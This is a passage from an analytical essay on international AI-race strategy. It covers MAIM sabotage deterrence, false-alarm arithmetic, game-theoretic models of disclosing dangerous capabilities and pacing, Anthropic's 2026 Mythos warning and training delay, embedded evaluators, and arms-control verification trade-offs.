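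Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspect projects over several years, and 2% of them, or 20, are near a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage. Monitoring catches 90% of these, so it flags 18 and misses two. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 projects. Only 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 16%, are near such a system, so a government that attacked every flagged project would hit the wrong target about five times out of six.

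Catching 99% of the dangerous projects instead of 90% would hardly improve this figure, since a flagged project would still be dangerous only about 17% of the time. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and disclosure can do that. Suppose nine in ten of the harmless projects admit inspectors, who correctly clear them, leaving only 98 harmless projects in doubt. Monitoring wrongly flags about 10 of those, along with the same 18 dangerous ones, so a flagged project is now dangerous about 65% of the time.

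Whether this prevents attacks depends on how sure a government wants to be that a project is dangerous before it acts. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a dangerous project succeeded, and that an attack always stops the project. If the government would lose 10 on average by using covert sabotage, sabotage is worthwhile when the chance that the project is dangerous is above 10%. If it would lose 30 by launching a missile strike, because the strike might start a war, the chance has to be above 30%.

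| Response | No inspections (16% of flagged projects are dangerous) | Inspections (65% are dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 98 harmless and 18 dangerous projects attacked | 10 harmless and 18 dangerous projects attacked |
| Missile strike | No attacks | 10 harmless and 18 dangerous projects attacked |

In this example, disclosure prevents 88 mistaken acts of sabotage. But it also makes a government that would otherwise have held back from missile strikes confident enough to launch 28 of them, and 10 of those still hit harmless projects. Better information therefore has the clearest calming effect when governments are already willing to act on weak evidence.

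The real figures are unknown, and the share of dangerous projects will probably rise as AI advances. If it rose from 2% to 20%, a flagged project would be dangerous 69% of the time even without inspections. A leader who wrongly believed the share was 20% would reach the same conclusion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than how fast it is actually advancing. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AI's military potential, though he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

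### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They explain what sabotage could achieve, but they explain less well how a government would know when to use it.

They reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but foreign projects are still hard to see. A government that has prepared for sabotage may also act on a false alarm that would only worry another government.

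Some critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months or years. Both are forecasts, since nobody has observed a recursion. A few months might be enough to carry out sabotage, but detecting the recursion and persuading sceptical leaders that it was real would take up some of that time.

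They argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not defined how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This answers the objection that red lines must be precise, but not MIRI's complaint about monitoring. A country knows at once when its power grid has failed, but it may not know when a foreign laboratory has stopped relying on human researchers.

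MAIM's proponents reply to the RAND analysts that it is useful even if it can't stop a determined state. It could slow that state down, force it to spend money on protection and steer it towards safer methods. This is their best reply, since even a delay could leave time for negotiations. But they go too far in saying that a rival would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions by protecting its project and rejecting demands for transparency. American companies also have to protect their models from ordinary thieves and competitors, so treating protection as proof of hostility would produce more false alarms.

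*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, is among the critiques that compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the objection as saying that states might not know who had sabotaged them, and so whom to punish. They reply that the victim doesn't need to identify the attacker, because MAIM works by disabling projects. That is true of the sabotage itself, but they also want small attacks to serve as warnings, and anonymous sabotage is a poor warning because the victim may blame faulty equipment or the wrong country.

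Some critics also doubted that governments would have enough foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as part of their job. Governments could therefore have the means ready, but leaders might still not use them. Mazarr sees little sign so far that Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive defeat in AI.

The RAND analysts called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the phrase fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that stopping this pursuit is self-defence. Their argument depends on the attacker being right that the project seeks dominance. If only 16% of flagged projects are dangerous, most of the sabotaged projects would not be seeking it.

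Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to verification, because wary rivals won't promise to stop unless they can detect and prevent cheating. States could begin by confirming where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. A state that demanded inspections of every very large data centre wouldn't have to prove a violation first, which would avoid the circularity MIRI describes. But the demand would still be backed by a threat. Iraq readmitted inspectors under threat in 2002, and the United States invaded anyway.

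### Who would choose to disclose

A project that is far from any decisive advance has good reason to let rivals see this, because it may then escape sabotage. A project close to one has the opposite incentive, because rivals would learn from an honest account that they must act soon, and inspections might help them decide what to attack. Mueller makes the same point about states in Kreps and colleagues, writing that transparency may reduce suspicion but tends to increase rivals' ability to attack. The leader that rivals most need to watch therefore has the most reason to hide. Arnold also warns in AI Frontiers that such a state might spread false evidence that it was behind.

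Silence becomes more suspicious, however, as other projects open up. In the example with inspections, 118 projects are still in doubt after the inspectors finish, and 20 of them (17%) are dangerous, compared with 2% at the start, before monitoring has flagged anything. Some of the other 98 may have refused only to protect trade secrets. A leader trying to avoid suspicion would probably not refuse outright. It could admit inspectors to one site and do its most important work at another, so inspections are much less useful if they cover only the sites a country chooses.

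The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, is more optimistic about openness. She argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because states would know what to expect. Her argument is most persuasive when rivals are roughly level or the breakthrough they fear is still far away. If one of them really is about to gain a decisive advantage, the others have one less reason to wait once they know it.

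A rival might not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies make the advances, then copy them and put them to use faster. In that case, sabotage would destroy the work China hoped to steal, so news of a breakthrough would lead to more espionage instead. This would be bad for the company but less dangerous than an attack.

The leader would do best to disclose facts that show which of its work is harmless without revealing how close its best project is to success. Such facts are hard to find in AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so checking one can expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different, for instance with separate hardware. This could spare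 ordinary commercial services from suspicion, but it would help less with a recursion, which could begin in a company's research department and involve no military system.

### Checking chips and surviving attacks

MIRI proposed moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett published a plan of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would limit the number of calculations used to train a model and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how they were used.

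Such a limit could reduce false alarms because inspectors would check the size of a training run instead of judging whether a model was nearly decisive. The leader would have to disclose its chips and how it used them, but not necessarily its test scores or methods, so rivals would get less help in copying its models or timing an attack.

The limit would become less effective as training methods improved. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 25,000 next year and 6,250 the year after. The plan therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Checking research would probably reveal more about a laboratory's methods than checking its chips would. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if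 states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

Other proposals from RAND analysts try to make attacks less attractive instead of making projects easier to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr combines resilience with formal promises between countries not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence about rivals, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single advance giving one country complete dominance.

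Resilience makes disclosure, such as letting inspectors in, less risky for the leader. In the earlier example, a missile strike that always worked was worthwhile if the project was more than 30% likely to be dangerous. If the strike had only a 40% chance of stopping the project, that threshold would rise to 75%, and a government that was 65% sure the project was dangerous would no longer attack.

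Some ways of becoming resilient would reduce transparency, though. Spare capacity and backups need not hide anything, but Mazarr also suggests concealing and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make inspections harder. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Resilience protects the leader, but it also takes away a rival's last means of stopping a project that really threatens it, so the rival would have to rely on the leader's promises and on staying close behind.

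## Warning of dangers and showing internal progress without helping rivals

Sometimes the leader has to disclose a capability so that others have time to protect themselves from it, but it would prefer not to tell competitors how far it has got. Similarly, a leader that slows down wants competitors to believe in the slowdown without learning how it trains its models.

### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure for unrepaired flaws, giving the details to the people responsible for the software before telling the public. It also published a summary of the model's test scores. Competitors could learn from these disclosures that Anthropic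 had such a model and roughly how good it was, but not how to build one.

Amodei later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now strategically important tools. He was arguing for regulation, but a foreign defence official could read the same sentence as a reason to want such a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

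OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme a week after the announcement. The expansion looks like a response, although the programme had been running since February, and giving defenders more access is different from hurrying to build a stronger model. Ding concludes that nobody can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if OpenAI hurried, it might have been reacting to the published scores or to the leak about Mythos in March. To show that the warning mattered, a researcher would need OpenAI's training plans from before and after 7 April.

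### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

Ding's model tests whether a warning alone, without published scores, could still make a rival hurry. In the model, a laboratory has found externally verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The laboratory is either advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone its rival could still match, or less advanced. If it publishes the evidence, defenders protect themselves, and the rival decides whether to bring forward its next big investment, such as a training run.

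When a laboratory discloses proof of danger, hurrying looks riskier to its rival. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, which would give the rival more to gain from catching up. The rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is sufficiently likely to be advanced.

Suppose that threshold is 40%, and that 60% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced. Publishing is worth 3 to a laboratory, minus the cost of preparing the warning, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2, because its lead is less valuable.

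If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often. Advanced laboratories would then account for 60% of warnings, so the rival would be wrong to ignore them. If the rival accelerated after every warning, no advanced laboratory would publish, because publishing would gain it 3 and lose it 4. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was not ahead, so the rival would be wrong to accelerate. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after a fraction *x* of warnings, just enough that 40% come from advanced laboratories.

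An advanced laboratory publishes if its cost is below 3 − 4*x*, and a less advanced one if its cost is below 3 − 2*x*. So *x* has to satisfy:

0.6(3 − 4*x*) / [0.6(3 − 4*x*) + 0.4(3 − 2*x*)] = 0.4

The solution is 3/5.6, so the rival accelerates after about 54% of warnings. Ding gets a similar result without the rival deciding at random, if the laboratory doesn't know how much the rival would lose by hurrying.

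At that rate, an advanced laboratory publishes only if its cost is below 0.86, while a less advanced one publishes if its cost is below 1.93. Out of 1,000 laboratories with evidence of the danger, 51 of the 600 advanced ones and 77 of the 400 less advanced ones issue a warning, so the advanced laboratories are less likely to warn the public.

A law requiring every laboratory to publish such evidence would end this silence, but it would also make each report more informative to the rival. Advanced laboratories would write 60% of the reports, and the rival would accelerate after each one.

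### Rewards and confidential reports

A government could instead pay laboratories to warn. If a subsidy raises the value of publishing from 3 to 4, more laboratories of both kinds publish, but the rival also accelerates more often, after 71% of warnings. If the rival kept to its old rate, the subsidy would attract enough advanced laboratories to make a warning a stronger sign of progress. The rival therefore raises its rate, which deters some advanced laboratories until their share of those publishing is back at 40%. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that the rival was accelerating more often.

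Laboratories could instead warn defenders through a confidential channel. Suppose a private report is worth 2.6 to a laboratory, compared with 3 for a public warning, because it reaches fewer people. An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.4 but avoids a possible loss of 4, so it prefers the private channel if the rival accelerates after more than 10% of public warnings. At any higher rate, all the advanced laboratories would report privately and the rival would have no reason to respond to a public warning, so the rate settles at 10%.

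| Out of 1,000 laboratories with evidence | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Public warnings that lead the rival to accelerate | Number of accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only | 51 | 77 | 54% | 69 |
| Public warnings with a subsidy | 69 | 103 | 71% | 122 |
| Public and confidential reports | 156, of which 81 privately | 112 | 10% | 19 |

In this example, the private channel doubles the number of reports and removes almost three-quarters of the accelerations. This assumes that rivals don't hear about the private reports, which is hard to ensure with software flaws. Google and Microsoft would be among the first defenders a laboratory would want to tell, because they maintain some of the most widely used software, but both also develop AI models. A government office could pass on the flaw without saying who found it or with which model. This would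 hide the laboratory's progress from domestic competitors, though a foreign state might still learn of it by spying on the office.

The rival's reaction also affects whether a warning makes anyone safer. In Ding's illustration, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by 4, so a public warning does more harm than good if the rival accelerates more than 75% of the time. If the rival accelerates 54% of the time, the warning lowers the risk by about 0.9 points on average, but at 71%, the rate with the subsidy, it lowers the risk by only about 0.1.

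Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory gains nothing from them except a smaller chance of an accident, because it would not otherwise accept the cost and the loss of its lead. Altman's remark matters because a company that also gains publicity or customers from a warning might issue one that makes an accident more likely. Anthropic's decision to warn therefore does not by itself show that the warning reduced the danger.

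Nobody has measured how often rivals speed up after real warnings, and the model assumes that rivals can still catch up. Researchers could test the model's main prediction by comparing the warnings that companies publish with confidential records of everything the companies' tests found. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator could hold those records.

### When competitors can see each other slow down

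In Ding's model, news of progress makes a rival hurry. Fudenberg and Koh show how seeing a competitor's progress can also make a firm willing to hold back. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached, and it would end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Pacing means developing at speed *g*, the same speed as safety research.

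If a disaster is unlikely enough, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, and transparency cannot help. If a disaster is likely enough, the firms can keep holding back even when they cannot see each other. In between, each firm is willing to hold back or race depending on which it expects its rival to do. When both hold back, it is because each knows that cheating would lead the other to speed up.

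That threat is weaker if the other firm notices late. Suppose outsiders can see a model only after a deployment lag *L*. During that time, a firm that cheats develops at speed 1 while its honest competitor develops at speed *g*, so the cheat is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*) by the time outsiders see its model. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, its lead is three months of full-speed development. The competitor can then race too, but no faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap.

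How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. For illustration, suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's profit by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by about 55%, both firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and *g* is 0.5. Suppose also that the danger is the same however far a firm goes beyond the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

| Chance of disaster in a year beyond the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
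|---|---|
| Below about 10% | None; the firms race |
| 11% | 3 months |
| 14% | 7 months |
| 18% | 14 months |
| Above about 40% | Any |

The America First Policy Institute put the real lag at about two months in early 2026. With an 11% chance of disaster, firms in this example could sustain pacing at a two-month lag, but not if they kept their best models internal for six months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through embedded evaluators, which would shorten the lag.

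Their conclusion is compatible with Ding's. The firms in their model of hidden progress start level and already expect each other to hold back, so an evaluator who confirms this removes a reason to hurry. An evaluator who found that one firm had jumped ahead would start the race sooner. Revealing progress can therefore protect an existing understanding between competitors, but it may speed up the race if they have none.

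Pacing is also harder to accept for a firm that is ahead. In the version of the model without hidden progress, the leader waits while the other firm develops at full speed until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but American officials want to keep their lead. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Beijing would then have to accept limits while remaining behind, which is a harder bargain than the one in the model.

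### What could a rival check about Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a change of pace, saying it would begin pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He also committed Anthropic to an experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

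A competitor can check very little of this.

| Anthropic's statement | What a competitor can see | What an embedded evaluator could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| It had planned to start pretraining in November | Nothing | The date in the internal plans |
| Pretraining will start in January | Perhaps a later release, which could have other causes | Whether the run has started |
| More than 100 people have changed jobs | Perhaps some new job titles and safety papers | Which teams they work in |
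| It will wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Nothing | Who used the model, when and for what |

Watching the data centres would not help much, because Anthropic's customers and smaller experiments use the same kinds of chips. Competitors do have one reason to believe the announcement, which is that Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and a listed company that misleads investors about its next product risks expensive lawsuits. An outright lie is therefore unlikely, but the company could still use the six weeks to improve its training methods.

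Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), but Lifland and his colleagues calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. They expected the 14-day wait, which outsiders cannot see, to slow Anthropic more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

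A competitor that accepts Lifland's figures would gain little by exploiting the delay and has little reason to be reassured by it. One that takes the six weeks at face value might see either an invitation to slow down or a chance to catch up. If it keeps working at full speed, observers will not know which response it has chosen, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a cooperative follower works at full speed until it catches up with the leader.

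In September, after some earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Disclosing a rule in advance is more useful because competitors can then tell when a company has broken it. They can't check a one-off delay this way because they never saw the company's original plan.

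Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions even without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Such disclosure could influence rivals without helping them build stronger models. However, Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that a company doesn't have to lead to set an example, but thinks a leader has more influence.

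### What outside evaluators pass on

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators have an advantage over testers who see only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have often taken place shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Tests that late do little to shorten the deployment lag.

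Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this material and publish their reasoning about the risks, with the aim of keeping the material itself secret.

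The separation works well against competitors, who would struggle to copy anything from a report like METR's November assessment. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some omissions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

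The competitor did learn, though, that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled in speed. Such news leads the rival in Ding's model to accelerate. An agreement on pacing would not require disclosing it, because competitors would need to know only whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit. Evaluators can answer that with a yes or no if the limit is clear, such as no pretraining before January. Anthropic would reveal almost nothing by letting METR confirm that no run had started. A promise that safety will keep up with capability is much harder to certify, because evaluators would have to explain their judgement, and the explanation might reveal what the model could do.

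Evaluators can also create new leaks, because people who work inside several competing companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Competitors also have to trust the evaluator, which is easier for OpenAI than for the Chinese government. A foreign ministry has little reason to rely on an American non-profit whose reports the evaluated company can redact.

### Inspection that exposes too much

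An arms control agreement between hostile states needs inspections good enough to prove that each side is complying, but such inspections may also threaten a state's security by revealing its secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

Suppose an arms race would do 15 units of harm to each of two states. Thorough inspections would catch any cheating, but they would also expose secrets whose loss would do each state 20 units of harm, so both would prefer the race. Lighter inspections would reduce that harm to 5 units, but they would miss too much cheating for either state to trust the agreement. There may be no level of inspection that both states can accept, even though both would like to avoid the race.

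*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this trade-off should be less of an obstacle for superintelligence than for AI in general. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which states can already observe from outside, so confirming that they exist reveals nothing new. States could keep their training chips separate from the chips that run military systems. And until someone builds superintelligence, no economy or army depends on it. The paper also argues that the risk of war or of losing control makes a race so dangerous that states should tolerate some exposure to avoid it. If the race in the example left each state worse off by 200, losing secrets worth 20 would do much less harm.

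They add that verification need not be perfect, because the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With the payoffs as given here, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival is doing the same. Even poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

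The low figure assumes that a deceived state loses almost nothing, since a state that holds back alone gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get in a race. But Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, so being the only state to hold back could be disastrous. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back too, and inspections have to be much better.

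Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Companies now use their best models both to serve customers and to speed up their own research. To rule out a secret superintelligence project, an inspector might have to examine that research, including the methods a competitor would most like to copy. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

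Technical verification could ease the trade-off by disclosing less. A device built into a chip might count the chip's calculations and report only whether a training run has exceeded an agreed limit. But the rival would have to trust the device. American companies design most advanced chips, and Chinese officials would suspect an American device of sending back more information than the agreement allowed. To satisfy them, the designers would have to let Chinese engineers examine it, which might mean revealing secrets about the chip.
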